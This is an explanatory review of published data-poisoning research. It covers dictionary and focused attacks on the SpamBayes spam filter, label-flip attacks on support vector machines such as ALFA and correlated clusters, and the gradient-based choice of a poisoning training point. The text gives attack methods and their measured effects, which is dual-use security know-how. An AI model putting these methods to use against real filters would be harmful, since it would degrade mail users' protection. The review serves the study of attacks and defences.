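In the example with 101 attack messages, the common word's score would fall from 0.048 to 0.047 if the attacker left it out. The score of the word with 5 occurrences in ham and none in spam would not change, because its raw score is already 0. No omitted word's score could fall by more than about 0.005. Nelson and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared word scores before and after focused attacks on three messages. Scores typically rose a lot for words in the attack and fell slightly for the others. This fall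 gives the attacker another reason to include as many words as possible.

The premise that including a word in an attack message raises that word's score can fail when the victim has far more spam than ham. Suppose a training set contains 100 ham and 1,000 spam messages, and a word has appeared in one ham message. Smoothing toward a neutral 0.5 raises its score from 0 to 0.25. If one attack message includes the word, the raw score rises to 0.09, but smoothing has less effect because the word now appears in two messages. The smoothed score therefore falls to 0.23. Nelson shows that, with the default settings, this can happen only if spam outnumbers ham by more than 4 + 3k to 1 after k attack messages, which is 7 to 1 for one message and 307 to 1 for 101. None of his experiments had a ratio close enough to this limit for the effect to matter.

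The premise about message scores has another exception, because SpamBayes ignores words scored between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, a message with two words that count, scored 0.05 and 0.35, has a score of 0.087. If an attack raises the 0.35 to 0.45, SpamBayes ignores that word, and the message's score falls to 0.05 because the weaker evidence of ham no longer dilutes the stronger evidence.

According to Nelson, this can happen only when a word moves into or out of the ignored range. It can't happen when a word jumps from one side of the range to the other, or when the message has more than 150 words outside the range. In the example with 101 attack messages, words that had never appeared in spam end up in the range if they had appeared in about 66 to 148 ham messages. Their scores all started below 0.01, so ignoring them usually removes strong evidence of ham and helps the attacker.

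So the 2008 paper's claim that message scores never fall is, strictly speaking, wrong. Nelson describes the attacks as optimal for a simplified filter that uses every word in a message. Finding the best attack on the real filter would require knowing future messages exactly and searching an enormous number of word combinations. The exceptions barely weaken the practical advice to the attacker, which is to include any word that the victim's legitimate mail might contain.

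### The dictionary attack

The two attacks follow from opposite assumptions about what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail must treat every word as equally likely to appear in it. The best attack message would then contain every possible token, including every name, number and misspelling. Nobody can write such a message, but an attacker who knows the victim's language can approximate it with a dictionary.

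Nelson and colleagues used the word list of the GNU Aspell spelling checker, which has 98,568 English words, for the basic version of this dictionary attack. Another version used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The two lists share about 61,000 words. The Usenet list's other 29,000 or so include slang and common misspellings, which people also use in email. The Usenet list did more damage in the experiments.

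A frequency list can also make the attack messages shorter. According to Nelson, rare words are the easiest to turn into evidence of spam, but any one of them is unlikely to appear in the victim's next message. In the worked example, the attack raises the rare word's score by 0.86, but only 0.1% of ham contains that word, so the average rise per ham message is about 0.0009. The common word's score rises by only 0.08, but the word appears in 20% of ham, so the average rise is 0.016.

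If an attacker can add only one more word, the common one gives the larger average rise in word scores but may not block more messages. In the example, messages made up entirely of common words still got through. The dictionary attack works by including tens of thousands of uncommon words, so that most legitimate messages will contain some of them. Nelson and colleagues left the best choice of words under a length limit to future work.

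### The focused attack

At the other extreme, the attacker knows exactly which message to block. Each word in the target then has a probability of 1, and every other word has a probability of 0. An attack message containing the whole dictionary would still be optimal, but a much shorter one containing only the target's words works equally well because words outside the target contribute nothing.

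In practice, the attacker has to guess which words the target message will contain. The contractor trying to block a competitor's bid may know only some of the names in it, and perhaps the template that such bids follow. Nelson and colleagues modeled this partial knowledge by letting the attacker guess each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability. The attacker can also add unrelated words to disguise the purpose of the attack message without weakening its effect on the guessed words.

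The attack can work even if the attacker guesses only some of the words in the target message. In one of the experiments, the attacker added 300 messages to a training set of 2,500 ham and 2,500 spam. With these numbers, the score of a name that had appeared in five ham messages and no spam would rise from 0.08 to 0.98 if the attacker guessed it. For a target with five such names and no other words that count, the formula gives a score of 0.23 if the attacker guesses one name, which is enough to make the message unsure. The score is 0.71 with three names and 0.94 with four, which makes the message spam.

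Names are useful to the attacker because they are usually rare in the victim's mail and missing from dictionaries. A focused attack can therefore change the scores of words that a dictionary attack would leave out, even though its messages are far shorter. A defence such as RONI, which tests whether a training message makes the filter worse on existing mail, can easily miss a focused attack because the attack need not affect other mail.

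## How much damage did the spam filter attacks do?

In the main experiment of 2008, about 100 attack messages in a mailbox of 10,000 made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Later experiments by the same group gave higher and lower figures, depending on the attacker's choice of words, the size of the mailbox and some details of how the group built the attack messages.

### The test mailboxes

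Nelson and colleagues took their mail from a spam corpus that the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) released in 2005. It contains 92,189 messages, of which 39,399 are ham and 52,790 are spam. The corpus combines emails from the company Enron, which became public as trial evidence, with spam from other sources. Its creators took care that nothing obvious would set the added spam apart.

To test the dictionary attack, the group filled a mailbox with 10,000 randomly chosen messages, half of them spam. They split the mail into ten parts, trained the filter on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once, a method called tenfold cross-validation. They added attack messages to the training mail, at rates from 0.1% to 10%, and compared the poisoned filters with a clean one.

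The attack messages contained the Aspell dictionary, the 90,000 most frequent Usenet words, or every possible token, which simulated the ideal attack. The group also tried mailboxes of 2,000 messages and mailboxes with a larger share of spam, but Barreno reports that neither change made much difference.

### What the dictionary attack did to legitimate mail

The 36% figure is for the Usenet list at 1% contamination. It is unclear from the 2008 paper whether this figure includes ham that the filter marked unsure. The paper's graph has two curves for each attack, one for ham classified as spam and one for ham classified as either spam or unsure.

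Later publications suggest that the 36% includes messages the filter marked unsure. For the Aspell attack, Nelson gives an overall misclassification rate of 18%, while Barreno and colleagues give a false positive rate of 10%. This difference would make sense if the 18% counts unsure messages and the 10% does not. For the Usenet attack, Nelson's overall rate is 37%, close to the 36% reported in 2008. So the filter probably sent only some of that 36% of legitimate messages to the spam folder and marked the rest unsure.

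Nelson also tested a shorter Usenet list. These are his overall rates at 1% contamination:

| Words in each attack message | Ham misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible token | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
| 98,568 Aspell words | 18% |

The 25,000 Usenet words did as much damage as an Aspell list almost four times as long. Nelson found only about 16,100 of the Aspell words in the TREC corpus, which helps explain the result, since the other 84% of the list could not affect any test message. He found about 26,600 words from the longer Usenet list in the corpus. If Nelson's count of the overlap between the Aspell list and the longer Usenet list is right, they share only about 26,800 words, not the 61,000 reported in the 2008 paper.

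Barreno and colleagues consider even the Aspell attack's 10% false positive rate enough to make a spam filter unusable. They did not study users, but their judgement is plausible, because someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would find five of them in the spam folder.

### Smaller mailboxes

The group's 2010 journal paper also gives results for mailboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. At 1% contamination, the attacker sends only about ten messages. Before the group applied any defence, the filter gave these verdicts:

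| Attack | Ham classified as ham | Ham marked unsure | Ham classified as spam | Spam classified as spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet (90,000 words) | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The attacks made the filter better at catching spam, because they raised the scores of words in spam as well as in legitimate email. A spammer who uses a dictionary attack therefore gains nothing until users lose patience with the filter.

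The two real word lists did more damage here than in the larger mailboxes. Under the Usenet attack, the filter misclassified 53% of ham instead of 37%, and under the Aspell attack about 35% instead of 18%. The attack with every token did about the same damage in both. The reason may be that names and header tokens missing from the attacker's list can still count as evidence of ham, but in a small mailbox the filter has seen few of them often enough to give them a low score. A name that occurs in 10 of 5,000 ham messages scores 0.05, while one that occurs in 1 of 500 scores 0.25. An attack that includes every token leaves no such words off the list, whatever the size of the mailbox. The group did not test this explanation, and its main experiments compared mailbox sizes only down to 2,000 messages.

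### Why the focused attack results changed

For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues used mailboxes of 5,000 messages and chose 20 legitimate messages at random as targets.

With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each token, the attack changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. Because there were only 20 targets, the margin of error runs from roughly 40% to 80%. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of the 5,000 training messages. In another test, with 100 attack messages and a 50% chance of guessing each token, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

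Barreno's dissertation, published a few weeks later, reports a much stronger effect. With half the tokens known and 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the targets nearly 100% of the time. Later tests by the group also found high rates:

| Experiment | Mailbox | Attack messages | Tokens known | Targets classified as spam or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | 5,000 | 300 | 30% | 60% |
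| Nelson and colleagues | 5,000 | 100 | 50% | 32% |
| Barreno | 5,000 or 10,000 | 100 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Nelson | 10,000 | 101 | 50% | over 90% |
| Barreno and colleagues | about 1,000 | about 10 | 50% | 94% |

(Barreno's text and the caption of his graph give different mailbox sizes.)

Nelson attributes the difference to two changes in the method. He gave the attacker a fixed share of each target's tokens instead of a fixed chance of guessing each one, so the attacker never guessed an unusually small share. He also chose only targets with more than 100 tokens.

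A change to the headers may have mattered too. The original focused attack copied its headers from real spam, including the lines that tell a mail program how to read the body. If those lines specify encoded text or several parts but plain text follows, a filter may misread the body and miss the attacker's words. Barreno and Nelson both corrected these lines. The 2008 dictionary attack used empty headers, so it could not have had this problem, and its result hardly changed in the later work. Since the group changed several things at once, the published results do not show how much each change contributed.

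The 2010 tables show how the effect on the target grows with the attacker's knowledge. They average 35 focused attacks at 1% contamination:

| Share of target's tokens known | Ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who knows only 10% of the target email's tokens usually fails, and one who knows 30% or 50% mostly gets it marked unsure. That may not be enough for the contractor who wants to hide a competitor's bid, because a customer expecting the bid may still find it in the inbox or the unsure folder. To hide the bid reliably, the contractor must know most of its tokens, perhaps from a template.

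### Getting spam through

Nelson's dissertation also measures the effect of training the filter on attack messages labeled as ham. In this "pseudospam" attack, each message combines the text of a legitimate email with header lines typical of the attacker's own spam. If the user doesn't mark such a message as spam, the filter learns to associate the attacker's headers with legitimate mail.

SpamBayes failed to block about 10% of the attacker's spam without the attack and more than 80% at 1% contamination, counting unsure verdicts as failures. Other mail was hardly affected, because it rarely shared the attacker's headers. When the victim instead labeled the same messages as spam for training, the share of ordinary spam that the filter failed to block rose to nearly 15%. The attacker gains much more if users mislabel the messages, but the experiment does not measure how often real users would.

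### How much of the damage was unavoidable?

Kearns and Li's theorem puts the unavoidable error at about 1% when contamination is 1%. At that rate, SpamBayes made errors on 18% to 37% of ham when the attack used word lists that would be available in practice, and on 96% when it used every token. Most of this damage therefore came from the filter's design.

The comparison is rough because the theorem assumes that a perfect rule for separating spam from ham exists, and it makes no allowance for an unsure verdict. Even the clean filter in the small mailboxes failed to recognise about 3% of ham. Still, the Aspell attack's false positive rate of 10%, which apparently leaves out the unsure messages, is ten times the minimum. The attackers reached that rate even though, unlike the theorem's adversary, they could not choose the labels.

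SpamBayes does so much worse because it scores each word separately, which lets an attacker who controls 1% of the messages dominate the evidence about rare words. A learner that limited the influence of each message as a whole might come closer to the theoretical minimum, although the theorem does not provide a practical learner that does this.

The percentages measured on SpamBayes do not apply directly to several other filters that use the same learning algorithm, including BogoFilter and the filter in the Thunderbird mail program. According to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a chapter in a book on adversarial machine learning, the damage to each would depend on how it uses the learned classifier in its final decision.

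### Is 1% a fair description of the attack?

A dictionary message is much longer than an ordinary one, so the contamination rate understates how much text the attacker sends, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. At 204 attack messages, or 2% contamination, the Aspell attack contained 7 times as many tokens as all the clean mail together, and the Usenet attack 6.4 times as many.

By these ratios, an ordinary message averaged just under 300 tokens, and an Aspell attack message was more than 300 times as long. Even at 1% contamination, the attacker supplied more than three quarters of the tokens in the training mail. Nelson and colleagues respond that the number of messages is easier to notice than the number of tokens, but concede that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect. Their response is weak for a mail server that records message sizes, because each Aspell message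 is about a megabyte of plain text if a word and the space after it take up about ten characters.

In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) also wondered how big the messages had to be, and suggested that limiting the number of tokens the filter trains on per message might help.

Nelson later argued that filtering out large messages would not solve the problem. A size limit could exclude more legitimate mail than the TREC corpus suggests. Fewer than 1% of the corpus's ham messages have more than 5,000 tokens, but it lacks many of the original attachments, and real mail may be longer. An attacker could also get around the limit by splitting the dictionary across several shorter messages or choosing the words more carefully. In Nelson's view, a size limit therefore involves a tradeoff between protection and how well the filter learns.

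Mason's proposal avoids part of this criticism, because the filter would still learn something from a long legitimate message. An attacker could get around his limit too by splitting the dictionary across messages, but would have to send more of them. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, delivering the Aspell list once would take 20 messages. Delivering it 101 times, as in the main experiment, would take 2,020 messages and raise the contamination rate from 1% to about 17%. Delivering the list of 25,000 Usenet words 101 times would take 505 messages, for a contamination rate of about 5%.

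A patient attacker could manage with fewer copies. Under the filter's formula, a previously unseen word scores 0.75 after appearing once in spam, so splitting the Aspell list across 20 messages would be enough to turn every unfamiliar word in it into evidence of spam. Nelson gives no measurements for a split dictionary, so it is unknown how much ham such an attack would block. Mason's limit would at least make the result at 1% contamination much harder to achieve.

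None of this applies to the focused attack, because its messages are about as long as ordinary mail. In that respect it is the more realistic of the two attacks, but the attacker must know a good deal about the target.

### Did spammers use these attacks?

Mason also doubted that the threat was urgent. He considered the dictionary attack very similar to one that he, Stern and Shepherd had described four years earlier in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004), and he had not seen spammers use such attacks since. He still thought that RONI, the defence proposed in the 2008 paper, might be worth adding to the filter.

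Nelson's dissertation offers some evidence on the other side, reproducing four messages that his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010 and that consist almost entirely of unconnected words. One from July 2007 begins "brocade crown bethought chimney". None of the four advertises anything, and Nelson thinks training on at least three of them would probably turn their rare words into signs of spam.

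Nelson says only that the messages may have been attacks. Spammers of the period also used random words to disguise advertisements, and these messages could be failed attempts at that. He adds that his group did not see enough of them to poison a large commercial filter such as Gmail's.

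## What happens to a support vector machine when training labels are flipped?

In a label flip, the attacker reverses a training example's label and leaves its features alone, whereas in the attacks on SpamBayes the attacker wrote the messages and the victim labelled them. Between 2011 and 2014, researchers in Germany and Italy studied label flips against support vector machines (SVMs) and found that the damage depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips. In one test with 20% of the labels flipped, random flips raised the classifier's error rate from 5% to 9%, while flips chosen by an algorithm raised it to 41%.

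### How a support vector machine draws its boundary

An SVM separates two classes, such as spam and ham, which it represents as +1 and −1. A linear SVM multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

f(x) = w·x + b

The SVM assigns the example to class +1 if the score f(x) is zero or more, and to class −1 otherwise. The boundary is the set of points where the score is 0. With two features it is a straight line, and with three it is a plane.

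Many lines may separate the same training examples. The SVM uses the one with the widest margin, which is the empty strip between the lines where the score is −1 and +1. The strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so smaller weights give a wider margin.

Real classes usually overlap, and then no line leaves the strip empty. The SVM therefore allows violations at a price, the hinge loss:

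hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

Here y is the example's label. A spam message with a score of 2 costs nothing. One with a score of 0.4 costs 0.6, even though the SVM classifies it correctly, because it lies inside the margin. One with a score of −3 costs 4. Training finds the weights that minimise

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses)

The constant C sets how heavily violations are penalized relative to the width of the margin. A larger C gives a narrower margin with fewer violations.

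The same classifier has a second form, which shows how much each training example contributes:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Each training example xᵢ adds to the score its label yᵢ multiplied by a weight αᵢ and by the kernel K, which measures how similar xᵢ is to the new example x. In a linear SVM, K multiplies the two examples feature by feature and sums the results. The experiments on label flips also used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. With this kernel, each training example mainly affects the scores of nearby examples, so the boundary can curve.

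### The weight of each training point

The weight α of a training point depends on which side of the margin it lies:

| Position of the training point | y·f(x) | Weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the margin, on the correct side | more than 1 | 0 |
| On the edge of the margin | exactly 1 | between 0 and C |
| Inside the margin or on the wrong side | less than 1 | C |

Points with a weight of 0 don't affect the boundary, so the victim could delete them all, retrain, and get the same classifier. The boundary depends only on the other points, the support vectors. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* treats this reliance on a subset of the training data as a security risk in itself if an attacker can manipulate labels.

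No point can have a weight above C, however badly it fits. Without this cap, a single mislabelled example deep inside the other class could take on enough weight to force the boundary around it. The cap is the main reason an SVM tolerates a few random labelling errors.

### Why the choice of labels matters

Suppose an example lies well beyond the margin, with a score of 3 on the correct side. Its hinge loss and weight are both 0. If the attacker flips its label, its loss under the old boundary jumps to 4. An example near the boundary, with a score of 0.1 on the correct side, already has a loss of 0.9, and flipping its label raises the loss only to 1.1. The old boundary then fits almost as well as before, so retraining should move it very little.

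Even when flipped labels cause a large loss, the boundary moves only if another boundary fits them better, and randomly scattered flips rarely all fit the same new boundary. For example, suppose the training set has 100 messages with two features each, 25 at each corner of a rectangle. The messages at the two right corners, (1, 3) and (1, −3), are spam, and those at the two left corners, (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), are ham. With C = 1, the SVM learns f(x) = x₁, which gives a vertical boundary with no errors.

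If an attacker spreads 26 label flips evenly, each corner gets 6 or 7. The correct labels keep a large majority at every corner, and the retrained boundary does not move. If the attacker instead flips 13 labels at the lower right corner and 13 at the upper left, wrong labels outnumber correct ones 13 to 12 at both. The retrained SVM learns f(x) = x₂/3, which has a horizontal boundary, and misclassifies every new message from those two corners, or half of all mail.

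The attacker needed to flip just over half the labels at each of two corners, so each flip caused about two errors. Real data are less tidy, but the algorithms of 2011 and 2012 also search for a group of flips that together produce a very different boundary.

### The 2011 heuristic

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov called their 2011 paper, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, a preliminary investigation. They showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert the training of an SVM. They chose which labels to flip using a heuristic, which tends to find good flips but isn't guaranteed to find the best.

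A later paper by several of the same researchers describes how it works. According to Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2014), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, the attacker first trains an SVM on the clean data and then draws a second boundary at random. Each training example gets the number

v = α/C − 0.1s − 0.1q

where s measures how confidently the clean SVM classifies the example correctly, and q measures how well the random boundary agrees with its label. The attacker flips the labels with the lowest values of v. Since α/C runs from 0 to 1 and the other two terms are usually much smaller, the heuristic mostly flips points that were irrelevant to the clean boundary. After the flip, many of these points violate the margin and become support vectors.

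The random boundary coordinates the flips. In the rectangle example, suppose the boundary is horizontal, with spam below and ham above. It agrees with the labels at the lower right and upper left corners, so the heuristic tends to flip those labels, which pushes the SVM towards the reverse of the random boundary. Most random boundaries are less useful than this one, so the attacker repeats the procedure many times, retrains the SVM on each set of flips, and in the 2011 version keeps the set that causes the highest test error.

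### Searching for the best flips

*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) of the Technical University of Munich, treats the choice of which labels to flip as an optimisation problem. The attacker has a budget, which in the paper's experiments is a maximum number of flips, L. The goal is to find the set of at most L flips that makes the retrained SVM's loss on test data as high as possible.

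The problem has two levels, because the attacker must work out which classifier the victim will learn from a set of flips before evaluating that set. Choosing the flips one at a time doesn't solve this, since each flip may change the boundary and therefore the value of all the others. In principle the attacker has to try every combination, and with 300 training examples and 20 flips there are more than 7 × 10³⁰. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert started such a search to find the true optimum, but gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

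Their algorithm, ALFA, solves an easier problem. It looks for flipped labels that the original classifier fits badly and that some new classifier fits well:

minimise (½‖w‖² + C × loss of the new classifier on the flipped labels) − C × loss of the original classifier on the flipped labels

The part in brackets is the quantity that SVM training minimises, so a low value means the victim's SVM will adopt the new classifier. The part after the brackets favours labels that contradict the old classifier. In the rectangle example, the original boundary has a total hinge loss of 52 on either set of flipped labels. When the flips are concentrated at two corners, the horizontal boundary lowers the loss to 48. When they are spread evenly, no other boundary does better than the original, so the attacker gains nothing.

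The algorithm still has to choose which labels to flip, and an exact choice between "flip" and "keep" for every example would again be impractical. ALFA therefore allows partial flips. It gives each example two copies, one with each label, and divides the example's weight between them. The flipped copy's share, q, can be any number from 0 to 1, and the shares must add up to no more than L. ALFA then alternates between two steps:

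- With the shares fixed, it trains a weighted SVM.
- With the classifier fixed, it finds the best shares by linear programming, which standard software can do quickly.

Neither step can make the objective worse. ALFA usually converged after 5 to 10 rounds, which took about three seconds for 300 training examples. Once it has converged, it flips the labels with the largest shares.

In the first round, ALFA has not yet trained a new classifier, so it sets that classifier's losses to zero. It therefore favors the examples whose flipped labels would most increase the original classifier's loss, which are the correctly classified ones furthest from its boundary. Later rounds replace the examples that do not fit with the rest. It is unknown how close the result comes to the best possible set, because the month-long search for that set never finished.

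### How much damage the flips did

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with three simpler strategies. One flips labels at random. "Nearest first" flips the labels of the examples closest to the boundary, which imitates a careless person who gets the difficult cases wrong. "Furthest first" flips the labels of those furthest from it, which imitates someone who deliberately mislabels the obvious cases.

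They began with artificial data in two dimensions, where either a straight line or a parabola separates the classes. They flipped 20 of 100 training labels and measured the error on 800 new examples:

| True boundary and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, linear kernel | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Line, RBF kernel | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
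| Parabola, linear kernel | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabola, RBF kernel | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

The linear SVM does badly on the parabola even without an attack, because a straight boundary cannot follow the curve. ALFA rotated that boundary by almost 90 degrees, and the resulting classifier was hardly better than random guessing.

The paper's claim that random flips hardly change the error rate is true for the data with a straight boundary, but on the parabola they nearly doubled the RBF classifier's error. Its broader point, that methods designed for random labelling errors can badly underestimate what a deliberate attacker could do, is still right.

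For a second set of experiments, the group used ten public data sets, each with the two classes in equal numbers. They asked what share of the training labels an attacker has to flip before the SVM gets 50% of new examples wrong, no better than guessing. Averaging their results for 200 training examples over the ten data sets gives:

| Strategy | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest first | 71% | 63% |
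| Random | 42% | 27% |
| Furthest first | 28% | 17% |
| ALFA | 27% | 11% |

With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on every data set. On five of the ten, it made the classifier useless by flipping fewer than 10% of the labels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert suggest that the RBF kernel is easier to attack because it spreads the examples thinly over a space with infinitely many dimensions, where a single flip can change the boundary a lot.

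With the linear kernel, ALFA had almost no advantage over flipping the furthest examples first. Furthest first needed fewer flips on four of the ten data sets, and on one, which consists of DNA sequences, even random flips reached 50% slightly sooner than ALFA. These results come from the paper's table and contradict its text, which claims that ALFA needed fewer flips than the other strategies with both kernels. In a linear SVM, an example's contribution to the scores grows with its distance from the origin, which may be why flipping the furthest examples works so well there.

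The RBF figures probably overstate the threat, for two reasons. First, some of the classifiers were poor to begin with. To reach 50% error on a data set of forest cover types, ALFA needed to flip only 2.2% of the labels, or four to five out of 200, but random flips needed only 6.6%. The error curves for this data set and two others appear to start at 35% or higher, so they did not have far to rise. Second, the group set the penalty for margin violations to 1 for every data set instead of tuning it.

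The training sets were also very small. As they grew from 100 to 200 and then 300 examples, the average share of labels ALFA needed to flip with the RBF kernel rose from 8% to 11% and then 13%. The experiments stopped at 300 examples, so they do not show where the increase would end. For the linear kernel, the required share stayed roughly the same, so the number of flips grew in proportion to the training set.

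These shares are far above the 1% contamination that was enough for the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. The comparison is loose because the data and the measures of damage differ, but each label flip has limited influence because it changes only one training example, whose weight cannot exceed C.

### Which strategy was strongest?

The two groups then worked together on the 2014 paper, which compared four algorithms with the three simple strategies. ALFA was one of the four. Another, alfa-tilt, is the 2011 heuristic with a different way of choosing between candidate sets: it keeps the set that turns the boundary through the largest angle instead of the one with the highest test error. (The formula in the paper maximises the cosine of the angle, which taken literally would select the smallest turn, but the text makes the intention clear.)

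The other two algorithms were new. One of them, alfa-cr, lets each label take any value in a range, not only −1 or +1. It calculates how a small change in each label would affect the SVM's loss, moves all the labels in the direction that increases the loss, and gradually fully flips those that have moved furthest. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had used a similar calculation in 2012 to choose an example's features.

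The fourth algorithm, correlated clusters, relies more on trial and error. It starts with several sets of one flip each. It then tries random changes to these sets, retraining the SVM each time to measure the error, and keeps the change that does the most damage. To keep the search manageable, it regularly discards the least damaging set. If a set exceeds the budget, the algorithm reverses the flip that contributes least.

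The correlated clusters attack was the strongest overall but by far the slowest, because it required so much retraining. On artificial data with a parabolic boundary, it raised an RBF classifier's error from 2.5% to 21.75% by flipping 20 of 200 labels.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also ran all seven strategies on five real data sets, using 500 training examples from each. This time they tuned C and the kernel's width on the clean data. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four algorithms raised the error to close to 50%, while the three simple strategies hardly reached 30%. Correlated clusters was especially effective on the DNA and seismic data, both with the RBF kernel. On two other data sets, ALFA and alfa-tilt did about as much damage as correlated clusters in much less time.

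Flipping the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary again worked well against linear SVMs but had little effect on the tuned RBF classifiers. This may be because an RBF kernel confines the effect of a flipped example to the area around it, and examples far from the boundary have few others near them.

Earlier theoretical work had recommended bounded kernels, such as the RBF kernel, whose values never exceed 1, because they limit the influence of extreme training examples. This does not help against label flips, since the attacker uses genuine examples in their normal positions. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues conclude that a non-linear kernel may even make the attack more effective, because a flexible boundary is easier to bend.

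### Random flips in later experiments

Later studies have reported very different degrees of robustness. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports that an SVM's accuracy was virtually unchanged until more than 60% of the labels were flipped, and calls the SVM remarkably robust. This result is hard to reconcile with random flips between two classes, because a majority of wrong labels would train the classifier to predict the wrong class. It would make sense if the data had many classes and the flips were random, because the correct label could still be the most common one for each kind of example. The result is weak evidence of how an SVM would perform against an attacker who chooses the flips carefully.

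*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found an effect at much lower rates of label flipping. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, flipping 5% of the labels reduced a linear SVM's accuracy by 2.75 percentage points, to 81.25%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points even when 20% of the labels were flipped.

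Researchers still use ALFA as a test. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) used it to flip 5%, 10% and 25% of the labels in artificial data, and the accuracy of the neural networks in the comparison fell drastically as that share increased.

### What the attacker must know and control

The 2012 and 2014 algorithms need every training example, its correct label, and the settings of the victim's SVM. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assumed the attacker has all of this in order to measure the worst case, and left less informed attackers to future work. They also assumed that every label is equally easy to flip. This is doubtful, especially for the examples furthest from the decision boundary, because a person checking the data would notice an obvious advert labelled as ham sooner than a borderline case.

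The attacker must also be able to change the labels. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues give examples of outsiders having this access. In collaborative spam filtering, an attacker with an ordinary account can report messages under the wrong label. PDFRate, an online service that detected malicious PDF files, asked users to confirm or correct its classifications of the files they submitted. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert add crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where paid strangers label data.

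The experiments assumed that the attacker could choose freely which training labels to flip. Crowd workers can mislabel only the examples assigned to them, and users of a spam filter or PDF scanner mostly label their own mail and files. But these users can choose what to submit, so they could craft a new example to suit the label it will receive.

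## How is the most damaging training point for a support vector machine computed?

An attacker who can submit training examples can make them up. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov fix the label of one new example, the attack point, and use calculus to choose its features. They start from a mislabelled genuine example and move it in small steps, each in the direction that increases the victim's loss fastest. That direction is hard to find because the victim retrains the SVM on the altered data, and retraining can change the boundary in ways that strengthen or cancel the effect of the move.

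### Two nested problems

The attacker adds a point x_c with the label y_c to the training data, then measures the damage on a validation set of labelled examples that the victim does not train on. The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

The sum runs over the validation examples xₖ with labels yₖ, so L is their total hinge loss. The score f comes from the SVM that the victim trains on the clean data plus the attack point. As with label flips, the attacker must solve the victim's training problem before evaluating a candidate x_c. Two problems nested in this way form a bilevel optimisation problem.

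The attacker wants to maximise the number of misclassified examples, but can't use that number to decide which way to move the attack point, because it usually stays the same under small moves and then suddenly jumps. The attacker therefore maximises the hinge loss, which changes gradually. As Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, the attacker uses separate validation data because the goal is to cause errors on new examples and not just on the training set.

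With two features, an attacker could try every position. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did this to map the loss for their two-dimensional test data, retraining an SVM for each position of the attack point in a square. This approach is infeasible for a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit, because even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ pictures to try.

At each step, the method only has to retrain the SVM once and solve a set of linear equations. It assumes that the attacker knows the training data and settings of the victim's SVM.

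### How the SVM responds when the attack point moves

The derivation is shorter if each training point's weight α is combined with its label, as β = αy. The SVM's score is then

f(x) = Σ βᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

The 2012 paper divides training points into three groups by weight: reserve points (0), margin support vectors (between 0 and C) and error support vectors (C).

Suppose the attack point violates the margin and moves by a tiny amount. If no training point changes group, the reserve points keep their weight of 0 and the error support vectors, including the attack point, keep their weight of C. Only the weights of the margin support vectors and the offset b can change. Two conditions determine how they do so:

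- Each margin support vector must stay on the edge of the margin, so its score must remain equal to its label: f(xᵢ) = yᵢ.
- The weights of the two classes must balance: Σ βᵢ = 0. This holds for any trained SVM with an offset, because otherwise a small change in b would lower the training loss.

Both conditions hold before and after the move, so their rates of change are zero. Let a prime stand for the rate of change as one feature of the attack point increases. Differentiating the conditions gives

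Σ βⱼ′ = 0

Σ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) βⱼ′ + b′ = −β_c K′(xᵢ, x_c), for each margin support vector xᵢ

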